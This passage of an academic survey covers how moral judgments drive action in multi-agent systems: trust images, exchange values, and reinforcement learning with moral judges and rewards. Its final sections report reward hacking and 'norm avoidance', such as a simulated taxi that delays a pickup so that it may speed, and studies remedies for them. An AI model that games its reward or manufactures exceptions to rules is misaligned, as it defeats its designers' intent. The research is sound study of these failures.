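Whatever method agent A uses to work out how much agent B is to blame, the result is only a judgment stored in A's memory. In da Rocha Costa's 2016 model, a judgment rule permits A to blame B, and an update adds the blame to A's moral model. But no function in da Rocha Costa's model takes the contents of A's moral model as input and returns an action.

Da Rocha Costa leaves this work to what he calls the moral design of a society, which means giving its agents architectural support for handling moral issues, especially moral contradictions. He lists the parts of a society's design that this involves, such as its system of norms, but does not say what the support consists of. Boissier and colleagues take up his idea that agents can hold moral facts as beliefs and use them in decisions, and note that he presented it "without operationalization".

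A usable function from judgments to decisions has to summarise many verdicts, and the summary has to be able to improve as well as get worse. The simplest rule, that a robot refuses to work with any robot it has blamed, meets neither requirement. One offence would have the same effect as a hundred, and a refusal would be permanent because the model does not define how to withdraw a verdict. By 10:10 in the warehouse, A has blamed B and C has blamed A, so under this rule B and C would be the only pair still willing to work together.

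### Images and trust

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, place two beliefs between judgment and action. The first, an image, is the judge's belief about how well another agent's behaviour conforms to a given ethics. They derive the second, trust, from the image and treat it as a disposition to cooperate.

To build an image, the judge collects the actions that the other agent performed during some period and runs its own judgment process on each. An action conforms ethically if the judge finds it rightful, and morally if a given moral rule gives it a high enough valuation. The judge then calculates

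`E = Σ weight(α) over EC⁺ / Σ weight(α) over EC`

where α is an action, `EC⁺` is the set of actions that conform ethically, and `EC` is the set of all the actions judged. The weights can depend on how long ago an action happened or how serious its consequences were. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the judge converts it into a valuation such as "improper", "neutral" or "congruent". In one example, any value of at least 0.75 counts as congruent.

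The formula for a moral image is the same, except that it uses the actions that conform to a chosen set of moral rules. A judge therefore has only one ethical image of another agent but can have several moral images. For example, A might find B excellent at shipping orders on time but poor at respecting reservations.

A trust function then returns true or false for each agent. Boissier and colleagues leave this function abstract, so the programmer has to write it. If it returns true, the judge adds a trust belief, which it can use in its moral rules and value supports. For instance, delegating a task might support the value of responsibility only if the judge trusts the agent that receives it. A moral rule might make it immoral to be dishonest towards an agent that the judge trusts to be honest. Since the judge uses these rules to select its own actions, its verdict about another agent can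 now affect what the judge does.

The definitions need some changes before a programmer uses them. They treat behaviour as a set of actions, and a set contains each member only once, so an agent that stole from Marian every day would have only one theft on its record. An action that the judge's moral rule does not cover has no valuation and therefore counts as non-conforming. Under a rule that only prohibits taking reserved stock, B could never earn a good image, because leaving a pallet alone has no valuation. The programmer could add a rule that makes such restraint moral, and count only the occasions when B came across reserved stock.

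### Images in a simulated market

Boissier and colleagues tested the model on a simulated market like the earlier one, with random and ethical traders. Every agent receives a message about each completed trade. Each random trader deals in either one asset or all of them, and the ethical traders belong to three groups with different theories of the good. One ethical agent judges everyone else, giving every action the same weight. It treats a ratio as neutral from 0.4 up to 0.6, improper below that range and congruent above it.

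The judge's ratios for agents with the same ethics stayed close together. Most other ratios slowly converged on a value that depended on the agent's behaviour. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) likewise reports that images in a market with six assets converged on values consistent with the agents' ethical settings.

Some agents that had to trade particular assets kept an image of exactly 0 or 1, because the judge considered either all or none of their possible actions wrong. A random trader that deals only in an approved company can therefore have a perfect image despite having no ethics. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model checks only whether behaviour conforms, not the intentions behind it. This makes the image a reasonable basis for predicting what an agent will do in familiar conditions, but a poor one for predicting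 what the random trader would do if it could trade something else.

The published results are about images, not cooperation. The market uses a central order book, which matches buyers and sellers by price, so a trader cannot refuse to deal with an agent it distrusts. The plan that Boissier and colleagues print for updating trust only adds trust beliefs. A programmer would need a second plan to remove those beliefs when a trader's behaviour gets worse.

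### Does A still work with B?

Suppose A has seen B come across reserved stock five times. B left it alone the first four times and took D's pallet the fifth time. A uses the market's cut-offs and trusts only agents whose image is congruent.

| How A weights the five acts | Ratio | Image | Does A trust B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 4/5 = 0.80 | congruent | yes |
| Taking counts four times as much as restraint | 4/8 = 0.50 | neutral | no |
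| Each act counts twice as much as the one before | 15/31 ≈ 0.48 | neutral | no |
| Taking counts ten times as much as restraint | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | improper | no |

At 10:30, A needs another robot to help it lift a crate. B is nearby and C is three aisles away. A wants to finish quickly, but one of its moral rules forbids delegating work to a robot it does not trust. With equal weights, A trusts B and asks it for help, even though A still blames B for taking the pallet. With any other weighting, A does not trust B, so the rule forbids asking it. A then asks C, provided A ranks the principle "avoid whatever a moral rule forbids" above any principle that would let it save time by asking B.

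C may refuse. It has judged only one of A's acts, blaming B, and found that this act broke the norm "ask first". C's ratio for A is therefore 0/1, the worst possible, based on one message. If C refuses and A will not ask B, the crate stays where it is.

Boissier and colleagues suggest tolerance as a remedy for such small samples. A tolerant agent uses a low moral threshold until it has enough observations. The programmer must decide how many are enough, and a newcomer to an open society could use the period of tolerance to cheat and then leave.

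The cut-offs matter as much as the weights. If A had seen only two earlier acts of restraint, the ratio under equal weights would be 2/3, or about 0.67. A would trust B if the cut-off were 0.6 but not if it were 0.75. B can also plan around the rule once it knows what the rule is. With equal weights, B can take every fifth reserved pallet it finds and still have a ratio of about 0.8 in the long run.

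Forming a team also takes more than A's trust in B, since the members must accept one another. Boissier and colleagues model team formation as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to. In their version, each agent also has its own criterion for when it may leave. Suppose A is in a team with B and C but would now rather work alone. If A's criterion is Nash stability, A leaves whenever it would be better off. If its criterion is contractual Nash stability, A may leave only if B and C would be no worse off without it. A robot with the second criterion may therefore have to keep working with a robot it distrusts because its teammates would be worse off if it left.

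A division into teams is "consensually stable" if it meets every agent's criterion, and sometimes no division does. The game takes the agents' rankings as given. A programmer could base these rankings on the agents' images of one another, but would have to decide how much A's distrust of B counts against the usefulness of a third team member.

### Services, credits and debts

A different approach starts with what agents have done for one another. Dimuro, Rocha Costa and Palazzo, in *Systems of exchange values as tools for multi-agent organizations*, base theirs on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of social life as an exchange of services. When one agent performs a service for another, the exchange has four values:

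- investment, the cost to the agent that performs the service
- satisfaction, the benefit to the agent that receives it
- debt, what the receiver then owes
- credit, what the performer can then claim

Suppose B carries a crate for A at 9:30. In this first stage, B makes an investment and gains a credit, while A gains satisfaction and a debt. At 10:30, B asks for help with a crate of its own. In this second stage, B claims its credit, A acknowledges the debt and makes an investment, and B gains satisfaction. The exchange is in equilibrium if all four values are equal within each stage and B claims as much credit in the second stage as it gained in the first, so that B gets back as much as it put in. Investments are negative in this scheme, so the equalities compare magnitudes.

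Piaget meant these values to be qualitative. An agent can rank favours, but it cannot compare the sizes of the differences between them. This fits how people usually think about favours, although it makes an exact balance hard to work out.

Credits and debts also tend to fade, because an agent may no longer feel obliged to return an old favour. According to Dimuro and colleagues, moral rules help prevent this by requiring agents to act in ways that preserve credits and debts. A rule that debtors must repay leads to action much more directly than a rule that permits blame, because it specifies who must act and for whose benefit.

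The two approaches can lead A to opposite decisions. At 10:30 A owes B a favour, so it should help B with the crate. But if A gives the taking of D's pallet ten times the weight of restraint, it distrusts B and may consider working with B immoral. Neither approach determines whether an agent must still return a favour to an offender. Many people would say it must, and a programmer could arrange this by applying the rule about trust only to new cooperation.

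Exchange values are also of little help in judging what B did to D. Piaget counts an action as a service, whether helpful or harmful, only if everyone involved understands it as intentional and directed towards another individual. B took the pallet to fill an order, and D's loss was a side effect. On this definition B did D no disservice, so D has no claim to compensation.

To get from values to decisions, Dimuro and colleagues draw on the sociologist George Homans, who held that people continue a behaviour when it brings them a profit (benefit minus cost). He recognised that pursuing profit does not always produce the best result for both partners, so the researchers add a central "equilibrium supervisor", which tracks the balances and recommends exchanges to correct them. It represents qualitative values as numerical intervals and computes its recommendations with a Markov decision process.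 The agents can ignore its advice, and the researchers compare simulated exchanges at different degrees of obedience.

Such a supervisor makes the link to action explicit, but only for agents willing to accept central advice. Robots from three manufacturers in an open warehouse may not all accept the same supervisor. Boissier and colleagues also object that the only explanation for a decision from a Markov decision process is that it maximises a reward. If A asked why it should help B, the supervisor could report the balance but not give A a moral reason.

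In *A Basis for an Exchange Value-Based Operational Notion of Morality*, da Rocha Costa and Dimuro (2007) turn this economy of services into a general notion of morality for multi-agent systems. They call their definitions tentative and suggest that the notion could make such systems more stable. In *Interactional Moral Systems*, da Rocha Costa and Coelho (2019) continue this work with a model of the social mechanisms that morally regulate exchanges in an agent society.

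Piaget thought the morality of an exchange depends on how the partners regard each other. In a heteronomous morality, one partner respects the other as a superior and accepts that partner's rules. In an autonomous morality, the partners respect each other as equals and accept rules that bind them both. B might owe obedience to a supervisor robot under the first morality but only a fair return under the second. If they disagree about which morality applies, they can disagree about what B owes even when they agree on every service performed.

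### Character and moral sentiments

Helder Coelho, whose criticism of the ordinary BDI cycle was mentioned at the start, approached the problem from inside the agent. In 2010 he presented the workshop paper *On the operationality of moral-sense decision making* with Paulo Trigo and da Rocha Costa. In a later chapter, *On Agent Interactions Governed by Morality*, the three describe morality as a regulator of choices, driven by principles and triggered by emotions. They argue that preferences and beliefs are not enough to describe an agent, which also has a character that directs its decisions. They also want to evaluate agents by reputation and satisfaction.

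Coelho and colleagues describe moral agents as rational negotiators that choose by "constrained maximization". The term comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers pursue their own benefit but cooperate fairly with others they expect to do the same. Before A decides whether to keep a bargain with B, it needs to estimate whether B will keep its side, and it could base that estimate on an image of B's past conduct. Coelho and colleagues also want agents to have a kind of conscience that recognises free riding as unjust, so that A would keep its word even if it would gain more by cheating. A programmer would still have to decide how bad B's reputation must be before A may abandon the bargain.

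Some of the earliest simulations in this area gave agents moral feelings but no procedure for moral judgment. In *Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise*, from the 1990s, Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell had agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some agents played rationally in the usual game-theoretic sense, while others had moral sentiments towards members of their own social group. The results suggested that rational play was not the best long-run policy for either the individual or the group.

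Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell (1999), in *Moral Sentiments in Multi-agent Systems*, varied the mix of agents in a society. Short-sighted, selfish agents did well at first but ruined their later chances because the agents around them retaliated. More generous agents improved their group's performance without losing too much themselves.

Generosity in these simulations depends on the other player's group, not its conduct. Agents therefore don't need to keep records, but a selfish member can benefit from its group's generosity. Warehouse robots that favoured robots from their own manufacturer in this way might excuse one another's offences and treat everyone else more strictly. The results are evidence that generosity can be advantageous, but not that agents should choose whom to be generous to by group.

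### False blame and forgiveness

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one mistaken reaction can lower both agents' payoffs. Suppose two agents each copy the other's last move. They earn 3 each per round when both cooperate, but if only one betrays, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If B betrays A once by accident, A retaliates in the next round while B copies A's earlier cooperation, and they keep taking turns betraying each other. Each then averages 2.5 per round. If A lets the accident pass, both return to earning 3 in the next round.

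False blame can start a similar cycle in the model of images and trust. Suppose again that A missed D's cancellation notice, and so distrusts B without good reason. If A also stops trusting B to be honest, the rule against dishonesty towards agents trusted to be honest no longer protects B, so A may start to mislead B. B then has good reason for a low opinion of A, and may mislead A in return. B's later conduct then seems to confirm A's originally false opinion.

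To correct the mistake, A has to find the original verdict and remove it from the calculation. The market program keeps only running totals, which take up little memory but do not identify the acts behind them. Da Rocha Costa's moral model would help because it records each act and each judgment separately. If A kept that record and calculated its images from it, a late cancellation notice could change B's ratio from 4/5 to 4/4.

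If the notice never arrives, only new evidence can repair B's image. In the market, every agent learns of every trade, so evidence keeps coming in. But warehouse robots may observe one another mainly when they work together. If A stops working with B, it also stops seeing B respect reservations, and its low opinion can last indefinitely. An occasional low-risk job with B would give A a chance to find out whether its opinion was wrong.

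Boissier and colleagues represent forgiveness by giving recent observations more weight. This makes A harsh just after an offence and lenient later. When each act counts twice as much as the one before, B's single offence lowers its ratio to 0.48. One more act of restraint raises it to about 0.75, which is enough for A to trust B again. When taking counts ten times as much as restraint and acts are not weighted by age, B needs eleven more acts of restraint to reach 0.6.

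This is closer to forgetting than to forgiving. A person can forgive an offence they remember clearly and still consider serious, perhaps because the offender apologised. The weights depend on when B took the pallet, so an apology has no effect unless the programmer adds a rule for it. B could also exploit the rule by behaving well just before it needs A's help.

Moral rules can govern trust itself. Boissier and colleagues give the example "It is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness", an idea they take from the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh. Cointe and colleagues mention leniency, intransigence and loyalty as other values that could govern trust. They also planned to define shame and use it in an agent's decisions, so that B's judgment of its own conduct would matter as well as A's judgment of B.

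### Blame as a strategic move

Once blame affects who gets work, agents have a reason to use it for their own benefit. Suppose A and B compete for jobs from D, and D has never seen B handle reserved stock. Boissier and colleagues note that an agent with too few observations can rely on reputation, which combines other agents' images of the target. C, which has seen B at work, honestly reports a ratio of 0.8. A reports 0.2, although its own figure is also 0.8. If D takes the average, it gets 0.5, which is neutral, and gives the job to A.

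D can defend itself by giving less weight to reports from agents it has reason to doubt. If C's report counts four times as much as A's, the weighted average is (0.2 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.68, and D trusts B. But D needs an accurate image of A to choose these weights, and A may have behaved perfectly whenever D has observed it.

Da Rocha Costa's judgment rules make strategic blame easier because they allow an agent to blame another at any time after the offence. A could see B take a pallet, say nothing for a month, and then publicly blame B on the day D chooses between them. The accusation would be true and would comply with the rules. A time limit on public blame would reduce this problem, but it would also protect offenders whose conduct was discovered late.

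Agents can also misreport exchange values. Only B knows how much effort it put into carrying A's crate, so it can exaggerate its investment to claim a larger credit. A can reduce its debt by claiming that the help was nearly useless. Each can then blame the other for breaking the rule on repayment.

The most promising protection is to treat accusations as conduct that others can judge. If C finds out that A has blamed B falsely, C can lower its image of A. The programmer could give false accusations a large weight, so that A would lose more trust by making one than it could expect to gain. But this only works if C can tell a false accusation from a true one that A cannot prove. If only A sees B take a reserved pallet, and unproven accusations also damage A's image, A will do better to keep quiet.

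## Learning moral conduct from judges and rewards

If a robot stores opinions of its colleagues, its programmer still has to write the rules that turn a low opinion into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a judgment can instead become a reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to earn more reward.

At each step a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns the most reward over time. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate `Q(s, a)` of the total reward it can expect after action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after each step:

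`Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))`

Here R is the reward it has just received, and `max Q(s′, a′)` is its estimate for the best action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose robot B's estimate for taking a pallet is 10. It takes the pallet, receives a reward of 4, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimate of 20. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, its estimate for taking the pallet rises to 11.2. The calculation is the same whether the reward is for a fast delivery or for good conduct.

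### Judges in a smart grid

In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) separate learning agents from judging agents. The learning agents manage the electricity of buildings in a simulated smart grid, where they can consume, store, buy or give away energy. Each judging agent scores every learner by explicit rules for one moral value. Chaput (2022) develops the design further in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, mainly in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

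There are four judges. Security of supply favours meeting a building's own needs, affordability favours not paying too much, and inclusiveness favours similar comfort for everyone. Environmental sustainability discourages trade with the national grid.

The judges are simplified versions of Cointe and colleagues' agents. They keep the goodness step, with its value supports and moral rules, but have no ethical principles. A judge sees the learner's observations and action. The action has six components, such as the amounts of energy to store and to buy, and the judge marks each one as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule, buying up to 100 W supports the autonomy of the local grid, and buying more goes against it.

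A judge's score is the number of moral marks divided by the number of moral plus immoral marks, or 0.5 if every mark is neutral. The learner's reward is the average of the judges' scores. In an example with two judges and three components, the first judge gives one moral mark and two neutral ones, for a score of 1. The second gives one moral mark and two immoral ones, for a score of 1/3. The reward is therefore 2/3.

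The system contains no ethical principles, so this average serves as its theory of right action. If three judges fully approve of an action and the fourth fully condemns it, the action receives a reward of 0.75, whatever the fourth judge's objection.

The marks also hide partial improvement. A household that cuts its purchases from 2,000 W to 150 W has done much better, but the rule still marks the purchase immoral, so a learner that tries the smaller purchase gets no sign that it is improving. Chaput's chapter points out that an ordinary mathematical reward function can register every small change but is harder for non-experts to read.

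Chaput ran each scenario ten times. The learners scored nearly 1 when only the affordability judge or only the supply judge was active, and about 0.5 when only the inclusiveness judge was. He concludes that inclusiveness is harder to learn, but a learner whose every action is neutral also scores 0.5, so the score alone does not show that the learners became inclusive at all. Scores did not differ significantly between a grid of 26 buildings and one of 101. Chaput takes this as evidence that the method scales, though the larger grid has only about four times as many buildings.

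The researchers switched judges on and off during a run to test whether learners could follow a change in morality. One scenario began with only the affordability judge, then added judges for sustainability at step 2,000, inclusiveness at step 4,000 and security of supply at step 6,000. Another began with all four judges and removed the same three in the same order. Chaput and colleagues report that the learners adapted their behaviour to the judges' rules, including when the rules changed.

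The second scenario is easier because it ends with affordability alone, which the learners could master almost perfectly, and because a learner that kept its old habits would already partly satisfy that judge. In both scenarios the learners adapt by further trial and error, so they still act on the old morality for a while after each change.

### Judges that weigh arguments

The successor to these judges, *AJAR* (2023), replaces their rules with graphs of arguments. Some arguments count for the verdict that an action was moral, some count against it, and neutral ones only attack other arguments. The judge first drops every argument that does not apply in the current state. It then keeps the arguments that have no remaining attackers, and repeatedly adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments it has already kept.

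Suppose the argument "the agent did not consume too much" is attacked by "the agent consumed more than average", which is in turn attacked by "the agent had been short of energy for several steps". If all three apply, the first and third are accepted, and the agent keeps its credit for moderation.

Unlike the earlier judges, AJAR's judges have data on the whole grid, so they can compare a household with the average. Chaput's chapter notes that this makes judgments more accurate but may conflict with the privacy of people who do not want to share their consumption data.

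Each judge must still turn its surviving arguments into a number. Chaput tried several formulas, four of which appear below for a graph with four arguments on each side. "Share" is the fraction of surviving arguments that are favourable. "Difference" is the fraction of favourable arguments that survive minus the fraction of unfavourable ones that survive, and "graded" rescales this to run from 0 to 1. "Offset" adds one to each count, divides favourable by unfavourable, and caps the result at 1.

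| Surviving arguments | Share | Difference | Graded | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 0 against | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 for, 0 against | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 for, 3 against | 0 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In Chaput's experiments, the learners scored above 0.9 with every formula and in every scenario, including those that switched judges on and off. The share, graded and offset formulas produced slightly higher scores than the others. But offset gives full marks to an agent with nothing for or against it, and to one whose faults equal its merits, so a high score under offset is weak evidence of good conduct. In all these experiments, the score is also the reward the learners were trying to maximise, so it measures how well they satisfied the judges. An independent test would have people assess the resulting distribution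 of energy.

Chaput also compared ways to combine the judges' scores. If a learner scores 1 for inclusiveness and 0.2 for sustainability, the average is 0.6, so the learner may neglect sustainability. Taking the minimum gives 0.2 and makes the learner work on its weakest value. However, if a badly designed graph prevents any score above 0.2 for sustainability, the learner gets no feedback on anything else.

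His remedy is to pick one judge's score at random, with probability proportional to its distance from 1. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the learner receives the 0.1 in 75% of cases, the 0.8 in about 17% and the 0.9 in about 8%. The learner then gets some feedback on every value, but the same action can receive 0.1 one time and 0.9 the next.

### Moral theories as rewards

If a moral theory is simple enough to write as a formula, the designer can do without judges. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave learners rewards based on moral theories and had them play repeated games in pairs. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. They used these rewards, among others:

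- Utilitarian: the sum of both players' payoffs.
- Deontological: a penalty for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise zero.
- Equality, a virtue: 1 minus the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum.
- Kindness, also a virtue: a bonus for cooperating.

Suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and its partner receives 1. With a penalty and a bonus of 5 each, the learner's rewards are as follows.

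| Learner's move, partner's move | Own payoff | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | −5 or 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| defect, defect | 2 | 4 | −5 or 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever its partner does in a round, a selfish learner gains 1 by defecting and a utilitarian learner gains 1 by cooperating. The utilitarian learner gains because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. It will therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, as will a kind learner.

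The equality reward favours copying the partner's move. Two equality learners can settle into permanent defection and receive a perfect score, since they are equally badly off. The deontological reward penalises betraying a cooperative partner, but against a partner that always defects, it is zero whether the learner cooperates or defects. The learner's behaviour then depends on details of the program unrelated to the theory.

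These formulas cover only a small part of the theories they are named after. The deontological one encodes a single norm of reciprocity, and the virtue rewards score one round at a time, although virtue ethics is about character. The formulas are simple enough, though, that researchers can trace a pattern of behaviour back to the reward that produced it.

In the games Tennant and colleagues ran, pairs of selfish learners tended to end in mutual defection. Pairs of utilitarian or kind learners learned to cooperate, but a selfish partner could learn to exploit a learner of either kind. A moral reward that works when every agent shares it can therefore leave an agent worse off in a society that also admits selfish agents.

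In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), the three researchers studied mixed populations in which learners with different moral rewards played the prisoner's dilemma and could choose their partners. Some types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards more cooperation. Partner choice probably matters here because a selfish agent that others avoid has fewer chances to exploit anyone, whereas a kind learner in the earlier pairs could not leave its partner.

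In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), they then moved from small learners built for a game to a pretrained language model, fine-tuning a small open model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with utilitarian and deontological rewards. These rewards are formulas that anyone can inspect, whereas developers usually train such models on people's preferences between answers, which leaves the values implicit. Fine-tuning could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had acquired earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with similar payoff tables.

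This transfer is narrow, because in each of these games the model picks one of a few moves with known payoffs. An office assistant that lies about a class to get out of a meeting has no payoff table. It would first have to recognise the lie as a kind of defection, which the experiments do not test.

### Rewards for helping the worst-off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, used maximin as a learning signal. Governatori and colleagues had used it to choose between whole sets of rules, but here an agent applies it to its own actions as it learns. The agent adds to its reward when its action improves the position of the worst-off member of the society, and subtracts from it when the action makes that position worse.

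Norms then emerge as patterns of behaviour that many agents learn. In simulated societies that gathered food, the norms of Rawlsian agents led to higher welfare, more fairness and a better outcome for the worst-off agent than the norms of agents without the Rawlsian principle. The Rawlsian societies were also more robust.

Suppose three warehouse robots, A, B and C, have 8, 5 and 2 hours of charge left. If A gives its turn at the charger to C, the minimum rises and A earns the bonus. If A gives its turn to B, the minimum stays at 2 and A earns nothing. By design, maximin depends only on the worst-off robot, so a designer who also cares about B needs to add another term to the reward. The designer must also choose the size of the bonus, because a small one will teach A to help only when it loses little other reward by helping.

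### What the learner cannot recover from one number

The reward of 2/3 in the two-judge example came from scores of 1 and 1/3, but two scores of 2/3 would have produced the same reward. Only the first case is a conflict between values, and a learner that receives just the average cannot distinguish the two. It also cannot identify which component of its action the second judge objected to. The judges' verdicts contained this information explicitly, but converting them into a number removed it.

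Chaput acknowledges in the chapter that averaging settles dilemmas in advance, so the learner never notices them. In the next stage, each judge sends its reward separately, so a learner can detect when no available action satisfies every value. It can then offer its user the alternatives and learn which the user prefers in that kind of situation. For example, someone might favour inclusiveness in summer and affordability in winter. Chaput tested this with invented user profiles, which shows that the algorithm can learn such preferences, but not that real people's preferences are stable enough to learn.

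Separate rewards preserve the conflict between values but not the reasons behind each score. A household agent may learn that a certain purchase scores badly for sustainability without representing the 100 W rule or why anyone adopted it. Cointe and colleagues want an ethical agent to be able to explain itself, but this one could not tell a neighbour why it acted as it did unless someone consulted the judge.

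### Forbidden or merely costly

Moral rewards such as the deontological penalty of 5 discourage an act without ruling it out. The learner would still defect against a cooperative partner if defecting once earned it an extra 6. A €50 fine for parking at a school gate works the same way, since a driver in enough of a hurry will pay it and may think of it as a fee.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) objects that AJAR, which he helped to develop, expresses its verdicts as quantities that an agent can balance against success at its task, whereas complying with a norm is usually obligatory. His own design, π-NoCCHIO, casts the learner as Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and gives it an adviser in the role of Jiminy Cricket.

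The adviser contains a model of each stakeholder, such as a taxi company and the police. These models supply arguments about whether a norm applies. For instance, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's model supplies the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which creates an exception. The police model supplies the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception, so the norm applies. If the norm applies and the taxi has broken it, the adviser sends a signal of −1. Otherwise, it sends 0.

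The taxi keeps this signal separate from its reward by learning two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It picks the action with the highest expected reward from among those with the fewest expected violations. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting beside the road, the speed limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
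|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. With a single reward and a penalty of 30 per violation, it would stop at once, since 100 − 30 is more than 60. Any penalty above 40 would prevent this, but the designer would have to know that threshold in advance, and a more valuable customer would raise it. If rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty can prevent every violation.

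Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding and no stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 in the first version of the task. In a second version, it reached the maximum of 140.5 without violating any norm.

In another test, a simulated human operator sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception would have applied. The taxi's state included whether the operator had done so, and the taxi learned to comply. It can therefore respond to such a change at once, whereas the smart-grid learners had to learn again. But it will not respond to a norm that the operator adds after training, because it has never learned what that norm requires.

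Under a strict ranking, the taxi will give up any amount of reward to avoid a minute increase in expected violations, even if the increase is only an error in its estimates. Alcaraz therefore also proposes a tolerance margin. With a margin of 0.3, the taxi would choose an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 over one with no expected violations and a reward of 10. In a further test, a taxi with a margin of one violation cut across the pavement and earned more. Violations within the margin don't count against an action, so the designer who sets the margin decides how much wrongdoing to ignore.

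The basic version also counts all violations equally, so briefly stopping on the road counts as much as speeding past a school. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms, and notes that weights would let many minor violations outweigh a serious one.

The stakeholders' models are needed only during training. Removing them afterwards protects their owners' private information, but it also removes the arguments, so the deployed taxi avoids stopping on the road but has no record of why. After an accident, an investigator could reconnect the models to work out which norms applied.

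### Satisfying the judge without following the norm

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designer did not want. Chaput imagines a household that hoards energy at one step so that it can give it away at the next and be praised for generosity. With AJAR, the designer could add the argument "the agent hoarded energy at the previous step" and have it attack "the agent gave energy". A record of which arguments applied at each step would also help the designer notice the pattern, since hoarding and giving would alternate. However, the designer can add the argument only after somebody has discovered the behaviour, and the judge must have access to the previous step.

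In the second version of the task, Alcaraz's taxi learned a different kind of trick. It waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may exceed the speed limit. Waiting carried no penalty while the taxi was empty. The taxi achieved its perfect score of 140.5, with no violations, while behaving this way.

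Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent stays within the rules but defeats their purpose, for example by deliberately bringing about an exception. He compares it with people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. A "vegan" Pac-Man in earlier research was forbidden to eat ghosts, except that it could eat an orange one next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earned points, so it had an incentive to bring about the exception by seeking out orange ghosts.

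Giving the avoidance of violations priority over reward does not help, because technically there is no violation. Alcaraz's remedy starts by distinguishing compliance from violation. A speeding taxi with a valid exception neither violates the speed limit nor complies with it. The agent learns to estimate compliance and violation, as well as how likely each norm is to stop applying. It counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have.

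In the simplest version, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms whose exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximises reward. The waiting taxi could have avoided carrying a passenger in the evening, so it would count as responsible and have to keep to the speed limit. If a passenger's flight had landed late and left the taxi no other choice, it could still use the exception.

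This test of responsibility depends on probabilities, not on the agent's reasons. Suppose warehouse robot B may take reserved stock only for an urgent order, and an order becomes urgent after an hour. B could delay the order so that it can take D's pallet, or it could spend the hour recharging its nearly empty battery. Both choices make the exception more likely than starting on the order would, so B is responsible either way. Another of Alcaraz's versions excuses an agent if the exception arose on the best route to a different goal and the agent expected to break no norm on the way. This version could excuse B for recharging only if its designer had listed recharging as a goal.

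## Societies of language-model agents

Alcaraz's taxi can follow a norm only if somebody has encoded both the norm and the arguments for and against each exception. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take a norm written as an ordinary sentence. Suppose a programmer builds warehouse robot A on such a model. The programmer's prompt, the text that the model responds to, contains the sentence "Staff may not take stock that a colleague has reserved", a log of the morning's events and a request to assess B. A replies in prose, with a verdict and a reason.

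This handles much of what da Rocha Costa's format leaves to the programmer. Nobody has to define when a conduct complies with a norm, and a language model is unlikely to praise B for respecting reservations when B was only driving to its charging station. It can also take D's reservation into account, which the explicit moral model cannot represent. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) similarly argue that formal logic is hard to apply outside simplified environments, partly because people have to translate each norm into it by hand.

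A's judgment is harder to trace when A is a language model. In the encoded version, A blames B because a stored norm forbids an act that a stored record describes. A language model's verdict depends on everything in the prompt and on what the model learned in training. Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so A may blame B in one run and excuse B in the next. The reason A gives is also generated text and may not be what produced the verdict.

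### Recognising norms in stories

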